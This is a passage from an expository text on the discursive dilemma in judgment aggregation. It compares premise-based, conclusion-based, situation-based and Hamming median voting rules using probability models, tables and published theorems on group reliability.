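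| Voters | Right about R, premise-based | Right about R, conclusion-based | Right reasons, premise-based | Right reasons, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.710 | 0.734 | 0.420 | 0.295 |
| 11 | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.568 | 0.166 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

As the number of voters grows, the conclusion-based procedure becomes more reliable at first and then less reliable. With 101 voters, it almost never grants tenure, even to candidates who deserve it, so it does no better than the dean who refuses everyone.

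Bovens and Rabinowicz's 2004 article also considers a "sophisticated" premise-based procedure that takes account of the size of the majority on each premise. The ordinary procedure ignores this information. With three voters and two premises, it accepts the conjunction whether each premise passes by two votes to one or unanimously, even though the narrow majorities may leave the conjunction more likely false than true and the unanimous votes support it much more strongly.

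### Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals

An overall average counts every error equally and weights each situation by how often it arises. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, kept the same model of voters but used a measure from signal detection theory instead. For each procedure, they calculated the probability of rejecting R when it is true and the probability of accepting R when it is false. R is false in three situations, so for the second probability they used the worst case, where one premise is true and the other false. If the two error rates have equal weight, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd number of voters from three up and every competence above one half.

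This is consistent with the earlier result that the conclusion-based procedure does better with three voters of competence 0.6, because the two comparisons weight the errors differently. At that competence, the premise-based procedure wrongly refuses a worthy candidate with probability 0.580 and wrongly accepts a candidate who is worthy on only one count with probability 0.228. For the conclusion-based procedure, the probabilities are 0.705 and 0.145. The premise-based procedure has the lower total, 0.808 against 0.850. But this total gives the two rates equal weight, which treats half of all candidates as worthy, while under even priors on the premises only a quarter are.

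Equal weights are also wrong for a court that thinks it much worse to condemn the innocent than to acquit the guilty. Let w be the share of the weight that goes to false acceptances. Alabert and Farré proved that the premise-based procedure is still better whenever competence exceeds w. If a wrong acceptance is twice as bad as a wrong refusal, w is 2/3, so the premise-based procedure is better for any group with competence above 2/3. For three voters this boundary is exact, and the conclusion-based procedure is better below it. For larger groups, the premise-based procedure can be better even when competence is somewhat below w.

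They also proposed a compromise, the "path-by-path" rule. It accepts R if the voters who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q. Suppose that three of seven voters accept both premises, two accept only P and two accept only Q. The conclusion-based procedure rejects R, which has only three supporters. The path-by-path rule accepts it, because those three outnumber the two who reject each premise. In groups of three or five, the rule gives the same verdicts as the conclusion-based procedure. In larger groups, its rates of false acceptance and false rejection fall between those of the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, and any of the three rules can be the best when false acceptances are weighted heavily.

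### What happens in large groups

List used the law of large numbers to work out what happens to both procedures as the number of voters grows without limit. Suppose the candidate is worthy on both counts and each voter has competence 0.6. In a very large department, about 60 per cent of voters accept P and about 60 per cent accept Q, but only about 36 per cent accept both. The department would therefore grant tenure if it voted separately on P and Q but refuse it if it voted on R, so it almost certainly faces the discursive dilemma.

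The same thing happens whenever competence p lies between 0.5 and about 0.707, where p² is below 0.5. If both premises are true, the probability of a discursive dilemma then approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, and so does the probability that a vote on the conclusion gives the wrong answer. Above 0.707, more than half of the voters eventually accept both premises and the dilemma disappears.

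If at least one premise is false, the dilemma also disappears, because a competent majority rejects the false premise and the conclusion with it. Both procedures then approach certainty on R, and the conclusion-based procedure is always at least as likely to be correct. But with competence below 0.707, the share of voters who are right about both premises settles below one half, so the conclusion-based procedure's probability of being right for the right reasons approaches 0 in every situation. The premise-based procedure approaches certainty by both standards at any competence above 0.5.

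List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005) sharpens the contrast by separating success on true conclusions from success on false ones. If voters are below the threshold, a large group that votes on the conclusion will reject nearly every false conclusion, but also nearly every true one. List compares this with requiring unanimity on a single question, which also avoids false acceptances but misses most truths. Such a procedure might suit a group whose only concern is to avoid wrongly accepting R, but it's a poor way to find out whether R is true.

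### How likely the dilemma is

List's model can use any probabilities of a voter holding each of the four consistent judgment sets, not just those derived from voter competence, as long as the probabilities are the same for all voters and the voters are independent. For a finite group of n voters, the probability that P and Q have majorities and R does not is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of dividing the voters among the four sets that produce this result.

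List's calculations show again how much small changes matter.

| Probability of accepting both, P only, Q only, neither | 3 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.094 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.098 | 0.336 | 0.543 |
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.113 | 0.711 | 0.999 |
| 0.49, 0.20, 0.20, 0.11 | 0.118 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.51, 0.20, 0.20, 0.09 | 0.122 | 0.420 | 0.263 |

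In the last two rows, only a few voters in a hundred change their minds, but the probability of a dilemma approaches 1 in one case and 0 in the other, because the share of voters who accept both premises crosses one half. Voters with competence 0.7 are close to that threshold. If both premises are true, they accept both with probability 0.49, P alone or Q alone with probability 0.21 each, and neither with probability 0.09.

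List's limits depend on strict inequalities, so they don't cover probabilities exactly on the boundary, as in the first row of the table. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, settled these cases and dropped the requirement that voters be alike. In their model, an adversary chooses each voter's probabilities from a permitted range to make the paradox as likely or as unlikely as possible, and the voters then answer independently. They allow any number of premises, any logical link between premises and conclusion, and thresholds other than one half. Under mild conditions, there are only four possibilities as the group grows: the probability of the paradox is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed positive level.

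List's sharp divide between vanishing and persistent dilemmas therefore doesn't depend on identical voters. How often real groups face the problem is less clear, because nobody knows which probabilities describe them. *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), the published version of List's paper, considers treating every possible combination of the four probabilities as equally likely. On that assumption, a very large group faces the dilemma with probability 1/8. List acknowledges that his evidence from real votes is anecdotal. A study of a 1990 referendum in California found that fewer than 6 per cent of the sampled voters had chosen the winning combination on three environmental proposals (two accepted and one rejected). Most voters would presumably have rejected that combination if asked about it as a single question.

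List also compared the discursive dilemma with the better-known problem of cycles, in which majorities prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If voters are even slightly more likely to put the correct option first than any other, the probability of a cycle approaches 0 in a large electorate. For connected judgments whose premises are all true, slight competence instead makes the dilemma nearly certain.

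### Conclusions that need only one true premise

Some conclusions hold if either premise does. A court may have jurisdiction on either of two grounds, for instance, and either of two trial errors may leave a conviction open to reversal. If R is true exactly when P or Q is true, then R is false exactly when P and Q are both false. List could therefore carry over every result by swapping yes and no throughout.

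When either of two grounds is enough for a conclusion, the conclusion-based procedure accepts the conclusion too often. Suppose that a trial contained neither of two alleged errors, and that each appeal judge has competence 0.6 on each allegation. Each judge then has a 0.36 probability of rejecting both allegations, and so a 0.64 probability of finding some reason for reversal. A large court that votes on the outcome will almost certainly reverse the sound conviction, while separate votes on the two allegations would almost certainly uphold it. Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal shows the same pattern with three judges, where one accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither.

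When at least one premise is true, the conclusion-based procedure is at least as reliable on the conclusion as the premise-based one because, as before, a judge who accepts the wrong premise still reaches the right conclusion. High prior probabilities for the premises therefore favour the conclusion-based procedure here, whereas low ones favoured it in the tenure case.

### More premises

If the conclusion requires k premises to be true, a voter who judges each premise correctly with probability p is right about all of them with probability p^k. When all the premises are true, a large group that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly reject it if p is below the k-th root of 0.5. This threshold is about 0.71 for two premises, 0.79 for three, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten.

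The premise-based procedure requires only that voters' competence be above 0.5 on each premise, however many premises there are. But more premises require a larger group, because the majority has to be right on every one. With 101 voters of competence 0.6, the majority is right on any one premise with probability 0.98, but right on all ten premises with probability about 0.8.

The problem with long conjunctions matters less to a group that cares only about its average success on the conclusion. If ten independent premises each have an even chance of being true, all ten are true in about one case in a thousand, so a procedure can miss every such case and still hardly ever be wrong. But a group would seldom vote on a conclusion it expects to be true so rarely, and missing true conclusions does matter when the premises are likely to be true.

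Longer arguments also leave the group a choice of which premises to vote on. Bovens and Rabinowicz give the example of a conclusion that holds when A or B is true and C or D is true. There may be a majority against each of A, B, C and D, but also a majority for "A or B" and a majority for "C or D". The group then rejects the conclusion if it votes on the four simple propositions but accepts it if it votes on the two compound ones. They list this instability as an open problem. The model gives some guidance, since a vote on "A or B" is itself a conclusion-based vote, with A and B as the premises. If the members are competent at judging the simple propositions, and their errors on these are independent, a large group should vote on the simple ones. If, like the climate scientists, they are better at judging whether some cause is present than which one, it should vote on the compound ones.

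### When one person's judgments are linked

All these thresholds depend on the assumption that a voter who is right about teaching is no more likely than anyone else to be right about research. This is probably untrue of real voters, because a colleague who has read the candidate's file carefully is likely to do better on both questions than one who has barely opened it.

List considers the extreme case in which each voter is right about P exactly when right about Q. The discursive dilemma can't then occur, and the two procedures always agree. If the premises are both true or both false, every voter accepts both or rejects both, so a voter's competence on R is p and Condorcet's theorem applies to the vote on R. List says that competence on R equals p in general, but it is higher if exactly one premise is true. Voters who are right about both premises then accept only the true one, and voters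 who are wrong about both accept only the false one, so they all correctly reject R.

Conclusion-based voting can still work if voters who are right about P are more likely to be right about Q. Let r be the correlation between being right about P and being right about Q. A voter with competence p on each premise is right about both with probability p² + r × p(1 − p). This exceeds one half when r is above about 0.80 at competence 0.55, about 0.58 at 0.6, and about 0.34 at 0.65. Above these thresholds, a large department will recognise worthy candidates by voting on tenure directly.

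The figure of 0.707 therefore applies only when a voter's errors on different premises are uncorrelated. To tell whether a large committee is likely to go wrong under conclusion-based voting, one has to know how strongly these errors are correlated as well as how competent the voters are. In a large group, the success of the premise-based procedure doesn't depend on this correlation, which is a considerable practical advantage.

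### Pettit and Rabinowicz's conjectures

In an appendix to Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, written before this model existed, Pettit and Rabinowicz (2001) worked through an example with three voters, a competence of 2/3 and even priors. They tentatively concluded that the premise-based procedure was likely to do considerably better at being right for the right reasons, and that the conclusion-based procedure appeared to do somewhat better at being right regardless of the reasons.

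Bovens and Rabinowicz proved that the conjecture about right reasons holds generally. The appendix gave the probabilities as 0.549 and 0.444, but the lower figure is an arithmetical error and should be 0.417. The advantage in this example is therefore even larger.

The conjecture about being right for any reasons holds only when groups are small, voters are not very competent or standards are strict. It looked more general partly because Pettit and Rabinowicz took a shortcut in the calculation. They first averaged a single voter's chance of a right verdict over the four situations, which gave 13/18, and then applied Condorcet's formula to three voters with that competence. But the voters are independent only within a given situation. All of them find an unworthy candidate easy to judge correctly and a worthy one hard, so across situations they tend to be right or wrong together. Averaging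 first ignores this correlation and makes the conclusion-based procedure look better than it is.

Bovens and Rabinowicz applied the formula within each situation and then averaged the results. In the appendix's example, this lowers the conclusion-based procedure's figure from 0.811 to 0.783, which is still above the premise-based procedure's 0.774. At competence 0.8, the shortcut of averaging first would put the conclusion-based procedure at 0.914, above the premise-based procedure's 0.901, but the correct figure is 0.891. The shortcut also implies that, as the group grows, the conclusion-based procedure's probability of being correct approaches 1, when with even priors and competence between 0.5 and 0.707 it approaches 0.75.

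Pettit was willing to accept both conjectures. He argued that deliberative democrats want groups to understand the reasons for their judgments, and that a higher rate of lucky errors would not help with that. Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that this depends on what knowledge is. If knowledge is true belief based on the right reasons, the premise-based procedure is the better way to reach it. On the "reliabilist" view, knowledge is true belief reached by a reliable method, so a small committee with strict standards might know more by voting on the conclusion. That reply needs some care because, in the example with three voters of competence 0.6, even the more reliable procedure was less reliable than refusing every candidate.

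## When the premise-based procedure is the best available

Bovens and Rabinowicz compared how well the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures reach the right answer for the right reasons. They counted the conclusion-based procedure as successful only if more than half of the members held the whole correct judgment set. If no set had majority support, the procedure gave no answer, which they counted as a failure. Hartmann and Sprenger object that such a procedure was bound to do badly, and that for a fair comparison the premise-based procedure should be tested against one that always gives an answer.

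Under their replacement, the situation-based procedure, members vote for whole judgment sets, and the set with the most votes wins, even without an absolute majority. The members are numbered, and if sets tie for first place, the winner is the one backed by the lowest-numbered member among their supporters. Councils do something similar when they choose between draft motions that each state a decision and its reasons.

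Suppose a council of seven is considering the harbour project. Three members accept both premises, two accept only that there is demand, and two accept only that the marine reserve would be safe. No set of judgments has four supporters, so the procedure that requires an absolute majority returns nothing. The situation-based procedure approves the harbour because accepting both premises has three supporters and each of the other two positions has two. The premise-based procedure also approves it, because each premise has five supporters.

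With three members, the premise-based and situation-based procedures can differ only when everyone submits a different set of judgments, since any two members who agree decide the result under both. At competence 0.6, at least two members hold the correct set with probability 0.295. The premise-based procedure also succeeds when one member is right about both premises, another errs only on P and the third errs only on Q, which adds 0.124. The situation-based procedure also succeeds when all three differ and the first member is right, which adds 0.097. The total probability of a correct result is 0.420 for the premise-based procedure and 0.392 for the situation-based procedure.

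| Members (competence 0.6) | Premise-based | Situation-based | More than half hold the correct set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.392 | 0.295 |
| 11 | 0.568 | 0.524 | 0.166 |
| 101 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.002 |

The complaint is therefore justified, although the premise-based procedure is still the best available. In a large group, about 36 per cent of members hold the correct set and no more than 24 per cent hold any one other set. The correct set therefore almost always has the most support, but almost never an absolute majority.

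Hartmann and Sprenger remark that the premise-based procedure's gains over the situation-based one are often small, which is true with two premises but not with ten. A member of competence 0.6 is right about all ten premises with probability 0.006, so the chance that at least one of 101 members holds the correct set of judgments is only 0.46. The situation-based procedure can't choose a set that nobody submitted, so its chance of being right about all ten must be lower than that. The premise-based procedure's chance is about 0.8.

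### Unbiased aggregators

Hartmann and Sprenger then compared the premise-based procedure with every aggregator that has no built-in leaning towards particular answers. To define such a leaning, they consider what happens when someone rewords a premise as its negation, which changes nothing of substance. In the contract case, P could become "the contract allowed the action". Judges who said yes to the old P would then say no to the new one, and the defendant would be liable when the new P is false and Q is true.

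A swap function makes this change to a judgment set. It reverses the answers on some chosen premises and leaves the answers on the others alone. An aggregator f is unbiased if, for every swap function g and every profile (x₁, …, xₙ),

f(g(x₁), …, g(xₙ)) = g(f(x₁, …, xₙ)).

In words, if all members reverse their answers on a premise, the group's answer on that premise reverses and its answers on the other premises stay the same. The premise-based procedure passes this test when the number of members is odd. The situation-based procedure also passes, because reversing everyone's answers on a premise doesn't change which members agree with one another. A rule that always answers no fails, and so does a rule that accepts P only with a two-thirds majority.

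The proofs also require the aggregator to treat votes on the premises the same way under the old and new wordings of the law. This excludes some rules that give weight to the members' answers on R. On the three-judge table, for example, the three judges' own sets tie under the Hamming median rule. If the judges all reverse their answers on both premises and work out R again under the original law, the rule returns a single set, with "no" on every proposition. The theorems therefore don't show that the premise-based procedure is better than the Hamming median rule in every situation.

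### The two theorems

The first theorem is that an unbiased aggregator's probability of getting the whole judgment set right doesn't depend on the prior probabilities. To see why, compare a situation in which P and Q are both true with one in which only P is true. Swapping Q and not-Q turns the first situation into the second. A judge who accepts both premises in the first situation has made no mistake, and neither has a judge who accepts only P in the second, so each of these judgments has probability p². Judgments with one mistake correspond in the same way. Every profile is therefore as probable in the first situation as its swapped version is in the second.

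An unbiased aggregator returns "both" on a profile exactly when it returns "P only" on the swapped version. The profiles on which it succeeds have the same total probability, c, in both situations. Each pair of situations is connected by some swap, so the total is c in every situation. If q(s) is the prior probability of situation s, the average reliability is the sum of q(s) × c over all situations, which is c whatever the priors are.

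The second theorem is that, if competence is above one half, the premise-based procedure tracks the truth better than any other unbiased aggregator, for any odd number of members and any priors. Hartmann and Sprenger prove it by starting from the most convenient priors, under which all the consistent judgment sets are equally likely. If k of the n members accept P, the odds that P is true are then

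(p/(1 − p))^(2k − n).

These odds are above 1 exactly when a majority accepts P, and the same holds for every other premise. Because the priors are even, the premises are independent, so the most probable judgment set is the one that agrees with the majority on each premise. The premise-based procedure returns this set. No aggregator can be right more often, on average, than one that always picks the most probable set.

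So with even priors the premise-based procedure is more reliable than every other aggregator, biased or not. An unbiased aggregator's reliability does not depend on the priors or the situation, by the first theorem. The premise-based procedure is therefore more reliable than the other unbiased aggregators under all priors and in all situations.

The result can have far fewer supporters than the alternatives. Suppose that, in a group of 101, one member accepts both premises, fifty accept only P and fifty accept only Q. Each premise passes by 51 votes to 50. At competence 0.6 and with even priors, the one member who accepts both premises is right with probability 0.36, while the fifty who accept only P are right with probability 0.24. Each vote for "P only" is evidence for P and against Q, and each vote for "Q only" is the reverse, so the two blocs cancel out and leave the evidence of a single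 member.

The theorems cover any number of premises and any logical rule by which the premises determine the conclusion, but they are about getting the whole judgment set right. *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) examines how to get the conclusion right.

### The cost of ignoring prior probabilities

The second theorem holds for all priors only because unbiased aggregators do not use them. As a result, they can reject a proposition that is probably true. Suppose that P has a prior probability of 0.9 and that three members of competence 0.6 reject it by two votes to one. The prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of P, and the votes multiply them by 0.4/0.6, which leaves odds of 6 to 1. P is still true with probability 0.86, but the premise-based procedure rejects it. Even a unanimous vote against P would leave it true with probability 0.73. P is more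 likely to be false than true only when the votes against it outnumber those for it by at least six.

This group would do better to accept P without a vote and vote only on Q. If Q has an even chance of being true, the group gets both premises right with probability 0.9 × 0.648 = 0.583, compared with 0.420 under the premise-based procedure. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a rule that always accepts P is biased. This rule is certain to be wrong whenever P is false, so it doesn't count as better under Hartmann and Sprenger's comparative definition of truth-tracking, which requires a rule to be better in every situation.

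They give two reasons for leaving priors out. First, an aggregator that used them would be combining probabilities as well as judgments, which is a different and more general problem. Second, a rule with a fixed bias toward one answer is hard to apply to other kinds of case. The second is a good reason against accepting P automatically. If the group used that rule for cases in which P is true only one time in ten, it would be right about both premises with probability 0.065. It is a weaker reason against adjusting the required majority to fit each kind of case, which a group with good records could do.

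Such a group would still need to avoid counting the same information twice. If members already lean towards P because they know that most claims of this kind are sound, their votes reflect the prior, and adding it again would give it too much weight. Alabert, Farré and Montes (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules for the Discursive Dilemma*, note that a committee's knowledge of the priors can also undermine the assumption that members judge each premise independently of the other. Handling the prior correctly matters less in large groups. With 101 members of competence 0.6, the correct answer leads by about twenty votes on average, which is more than enough to outweigh prior odds of 9 to 1.

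### The other assumptions

Hartmann and Sprenger note that the situation-based procedure does better than the premise-based one if competence is below one half. The proof still holds if members are better at judging P than Q, as long as no member is better than another at judging either premise. If some members are more competent than others, a simple majority is no longer the best guide, because the more competent members' votes should count for more.

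Members must also be as good at recognising true premises as false ones. Suppose they accept a true premise with probability 0.9 but reject a false one with probability only 0.6. A no vote is then stronger evidence than a yes vote, because members seldom reject true premises but often accept false ones. Each yes multiplies the odds in favour of the premise by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each no divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the premise was equally likely to be true or false before the vote, a vote of two to one in favour lowers the odds from 1 to 0.84, so the premise is more likely to be false than true.

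The assumption that a member's errors on different premises are unrelated may matter most. Let r again be the correlation between being right about P and being right about Q. For three members, the premise-based procedure is better than the situation-based one only if r is below (2p − 1)/(2p). This limit is one sixth at competence 0.6 and 0.375 at 0.8. Above it, a member who is wrong about one premise is so likely to be wrong about the other that whole judgment sets contain information that is lost when the premises are tallied separately. In a department where some colleagues have read the file and others haven't, r could easily exceed one sixth. As a group that votes on the premises grows, its probability of being right still approaches 1, but when errors are correlated the premise-based procedure is no longer the best unbiased one.

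The premises must be logically independent, meaning that every combination of answers to them is possible. Suppose exactly one of three suspects committed a crime, and the premises are "A did it", "B did it" and "C did it". If three detectives each name a different suspect, the majority rejects all three premises, even though one must be true. But Hartmann and Sprenger don't require the premises to be independent in probability. Unlike Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, theirs allows good teachers to be more likely than bad ones to be good researchers, and it allows the two premises to have different priors.

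Finally, the premises have to settle the conclusion, and members must have no other evidence about it, as the climate scientists did.

### When one kind of error is worse

Alabert and Farré use signal-detection analysis to weigh wrong acceptances of R against wrong refusals. They plot each rule with the probability of accepting a false conclusion on the horizontal axis and the probability of accepting a true one on the vertical axis. A perfect rule would be in the top left corner. Rules that accept at random lie on the diagonal, and cautious rules are near the bottom left.

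With eleven members of competence 0.6, the premise-based procedure accepts a true conclusion with probability 0.568. It accepts a false one with probability 0.186 in the worst case, when only one premise is true. The conclusion-based procedure accepts conclusions much less often, with probabilities of 0.166 and 0.028, and the path-by-path rule lies between the two, at 0.257 and 0.048. Which rule is best depends on w, the share of the weight given to wrong acceptances.

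| Competence (11 members) | Premise-based is best | Path-by-path is best | Conclusion-based is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | w below 0.69 | w from 0.69 to 0.82 | w above 0.82 |
| 0.75 | w below 0.87 | w from 0.87 to 0.98 | w above 0.98 |
| 0.9 | w below 0.96 | w from 0.96 to 0.9995 | w above 0.9995 |

A competent group is justified in giving up the premise-based procedure only if it considers wrongly accepting a conclusion far worse than wrongly refusing one. Greater competence reduces wrong refusals much more than greater group size does. To accept true conclusions with probability 0.95, the procedure needs 95 members if their competence is 0.6, but only 13 if it is 0.75 and 5 if it is 0.9.

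Alabert and colleagues looked beyond these three rules to all rules that treat the two premises alike and never switch from accepting R to rejecting it because a member has changed an answer from no to yes. They proved that the premise-based procedure is optimal among these rules, for groups of any odd size, if competence is at least both w and 2(1 − w)/(2 − w). With equal weights (w = 1/2), a competence of 2/3 is enough. If wrong acceptances carry only a third of the weight (w = 1/3), the requirement rises to 0.8, because this weighting favors rules that accept R more readily than the premise-based procedure does.

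Below these levels, the best rule can accept R even when majorities reject both Q and R. Suppose that one of three members accepts both premises and the other two accept only P. At competence 0.6 and with equal weights, the optimal rule accepts R. Equal weights amount to assuming that R is true in half of all cases and that exactly one premise is true in the rest. On that assumption, given these votes, R is true with probability 0.53.

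The conclusion-based procedure is never optimal. If two judges accept both premises and the third rejects both, each premise passes by two votes to one, as in the three-judge table. Under the model's assumptions, the two profiles are equally good evidence for R, so the best rule must give the same verdict on both. The conclusion-based procedure instead accepts R in this profile and rejects it in the table. It can still be more reliable than the premise-based procedure. With three voters of competence 0.6 and even priors, its reliability is 0.734, compared with 0.710 for the premise-based procedure. But accepting R only when all three voters accept both premises is more reliable than either, at 0.754.

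### Practical objections to voting on premises

Some groups would find it hard to vote on the premises, however accurate the results. Hartmann and Sprenger point out that a public council often debates a motion that contains both a decision and the reasons for it. Splitting the motion into separate ballots takes time and may be impractical. Members may also want to vote on the decision itself, and if they reject it after accepting the premises, usually no institution can force them to be consistent. The winning judgment set may also have very few supporters, as in the group of 101 where only one member held it.

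They accept that these drawbacks are real, but think they may be negligible for a committee that meets in private and wants the truth. They suggest that the members of such a committee discuss the premises before voting, to try to agree on the reasons. This carries a risk, because discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them, and the votes that follow are no longer independent. For bodies that meet in public under formal rules, they consider the drawbacks severe and suggest the situation-based procedure instead, which is often only slightly less accurate.

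The substitute avoids splitting the motion, but it doesn't guarantee broad support. In the harbour example it approves the project with three votes out of seven, although the other four members oppose it. In small groups it also relies heavily on the tie-break. Three members of competence 0.6 submit three different sets with probability 0.35, and the first member then decides everything. The number of draft motions needed also rises from four for two premises to 1,024 for ten.

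Voting on the premises also has a political advantage. Bovens and Rabinowicz relate it to the democratic ideal that citizens should be able to contest a decision by questioning the reasons behind it. A council that votes on whether the reserve would be safe makes a public claim that a marine biologist can challenge. The situation-based procedure has the same advantage because the winning motion includes its reasons.

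## The Hamming median rule and other distance-based rules

Under the situation-based procedure, a member who disagrees with the winning judgment set about one premise counts against it as much as a member who disagrees about everything. The Hamming median rule also returns a whole judgment set, but it accounts for the extent of each member's disagreement by minimising the total number of disagreements with the members' sets.

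Dietrich and List use "median rule" for a different rule, the issue-by-issue median, which takes the middle answer on each question separately. On yes-or-no questions the middle answer is the majority answer, so their rule returns the inconsistent verdict on the three-judge table. The Hamming median rule avoids this because it considers only consistent sets. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2018) lists "Prototype", "maximum weighted agenda rule" and "simple scoring rule" among the other names for the Hamming median rule. Computer scientists often call it "merging" or "fusion".

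### Distances on the three-judge table

The Hamming distance between two judgment sets is the number of questions on which they differ. Judge 1 accepts P, Q and R, and judge 2 accepts only P. Their sets differ on Q and R, so the distance is 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the full calculation for the court.

| Possible verdict | Distance from judge 1 (P, Q and R) | Distance from judge 2 (P only) | Distance from judge 3 (Q only) | Total |
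|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to P, Q and R | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes to P only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes to Q only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No to all three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three sets tie. The defendant is liable in one and not in the other two, so the court still needs a tie-break to reach a verdict.

Larger groups often avoid the tie. In the harbour council of seven, three members accepted both premises, two accepted only the first and two accepted only the second. The total distance is 8 for approving the harbour, 10 for accepting just one premise and 13 for rejecting both. The rule therefore approves the harbour, as the premise-based procedure does. With an odd number of members, both rules return the majority set whenever it is consistent, so they can differ only when majorities accept P and Q but reject R.

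### Changing the weight of the conclusion

The Hamming distance gives disagreements about P, Q and R equal weight. Hartmann and colleagues generalised the rule by giving disagreements about R a weight of t. On the three-judge table, the total distance becomes 2 + 2t for accepting everything, 3 + t for accepting only one premise, and 4 + t for rejecting everything. The rule therefore accepts R if t is below 1 and rejects it if t is above 1, in which case the two sets that accept only one premise tie.

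The general condition is simple. Let the margin on a proposition be the number of members who accept it minus the number who reject it. The rule accepts R if, for each premise,

(margin on the premise) + t × (margin on R) > 0.

With t = 0, only the premises matter, so the rule is the premise-based procedure. As t grows, the margin on R outweighs the margins on the premises, and the rule approaches the conclusion-based procedure. In the harbour example, each premise has a margin of 3 and the conclusion a margin of −1, so the council approves the project for any t below 3.

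When t = 1, this becomes the condition of Alabert and Farré's path-by-path rule, which requires the members who accept both premises to outnumber those who reject P and, separately, those who reject Q. The two rules therefore give the same verdict on R if ties count as rejections. The condition always holds when more than two thirds of the members accept each premise.

### Counting the same evidence twice

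An obvious objection to giving R any weight is that members in the standard model deduce R from the premises, so every mistake about R begins as a mistake about a premise. In an earlier version of their study, Hartmann and colleagues showed that the numbers of votes for P and for Q are "sufficient statistics". Once someone knows these two numbers, learning how many members accept R doesn't change the probability that P, Q or R is true.

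The Hamming distance nevertheless counts some mistakes twice. Suppose that P and Q are both true and a judge wrongly rejects Q. The judge must then also reject R, so the judge's set is at distance 2 from the truth. If only Q is true and a judge wrongly rejects it, the distance is 1. In the standard model the two mistakes are equally probable.

Duddy and Piggins made this objection in 2012 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed measuring distance by the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one judgment set into the other. On the contract agenda, this distance is the number of premises on which the two sets differ, so minimising it gives the premise-based procedure.

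Even so, t = 0 is not always best. The premise-based procedure is the best unbiased way to get the whole judgment set right, but it can accept R too readily because it ignores the size of the majorities. A positive t makes the group reject R in many cases where narrow majorities for P and Q leave R more likely false than true. The votes on R add no evidence, but giving them some weight makes the group more cautious about accepting R, which sometimes helps.

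### When the closest set is the most likely one

Another defence of the Hamming median rule is statistical. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, worked out when minimising distance gives a maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the answer that would make the observed votes most probable.

Suppose that members vote independently and that the probability of submitting a judgment set falls by a constant factor ε, between 0 and 1, with each additional disagreement with the truth. If x is the true set and d(x, v) is the distance from x to v, a member submits v with probability

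ε^d(x, v) / E(x).

Here E(x) is the sum of ε^d(x, y) over all consistent sets y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities for all n members gives the probability of the whole profile, ε^D(x) / E(x)^n, where D(x) is the total distance from x to the members' sets. If E(x) is the same for every possible truth, the set with the smallest total distance is the most likely one. If E(x) varies, a different set might be the most likely.

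On the contract agenda, E(x) varies. For example, a judge might form separate impressions of P, Q and R, each wrong with probability 0.4, and start again whenever the three are inconsistent. This produces the probabilities above, with ε = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

| True judgment set | Distances to the other three sets | E(x) | Value at ε = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to P, Q and R | 2, 2, 3 | 1 + 2ε² + ε³ | 2.19 |
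| Yes to P only, or to Q only | 1, 2, 2 | 1 + ε + 2ε² | 2.56 |
| No to all three | 1, 1, 3 | 1 + 2ε + ε³ | 2.63 |

When P, Q and R are all true, no other consistent set is only one disagreement away, and a judge submits the correct set with probability 1/2.19, or 0.46. When all three are false, two other consistent sets are one disagreement away, and the probability drops to 0.38. The Hamming median rule ignores this difference. It gives a three-way tie on the three-judge table, although the votes are 1.6 times as probable if P, Q and R are all true as if only P is true. A court that wants the maximum-likelihood set should therefore accept R, even under the error model that best suits the rule.

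Pivato shows that the rule picks the most probable set for someone whose prior probabilities are proportional to E(x)^n, where n is the number of judges. For three judges, these priors are 0.17 for the set that accepts everything, 0.27 for each set that accepts one premise, and 0.29 for the set that rejects everything. For 101 judges, the prior for accepting everything is less than one in a hundred million, but a person's opinion of a contract before hearing the judges should not depend on how many judges there are.

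The problem disappears when t = 0. Every set then has two others at distance 1 and one at distance 2, so E(x) is (1 + ε)² whatever the truth is. If ε is (1 − p)/p, the probabilities match the standard model's, and the premise-based procedure gives the maximum-likelihood set.

### Why rankings are different

Kemeny's rule, from 1959, is the counterpart of the Hamming median rule for rankings. It treats each pair of options as one question and chooses the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) reports that the economist Peyton Young proved that this rule gives the maximum-likelihood ranking for any number of options. In Young's model, there is a correct ranking, and voters are more likely than not to order any given pair correctly.

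Young's result holds because E(x) is the same for every ranking. With three options, there are six possible rankings, and each has two others at distance 1, two at distance 2 and one at distance 3. With any number of options, renaming them can turn any ranking into any other without changing the distances between rankings. Pivato found the same symmetry when a group elects a committee of fixed size. Most agendas with premises and conclusions lack this symmetry, so Young's theorem does not support using the Hamming median rule in court.

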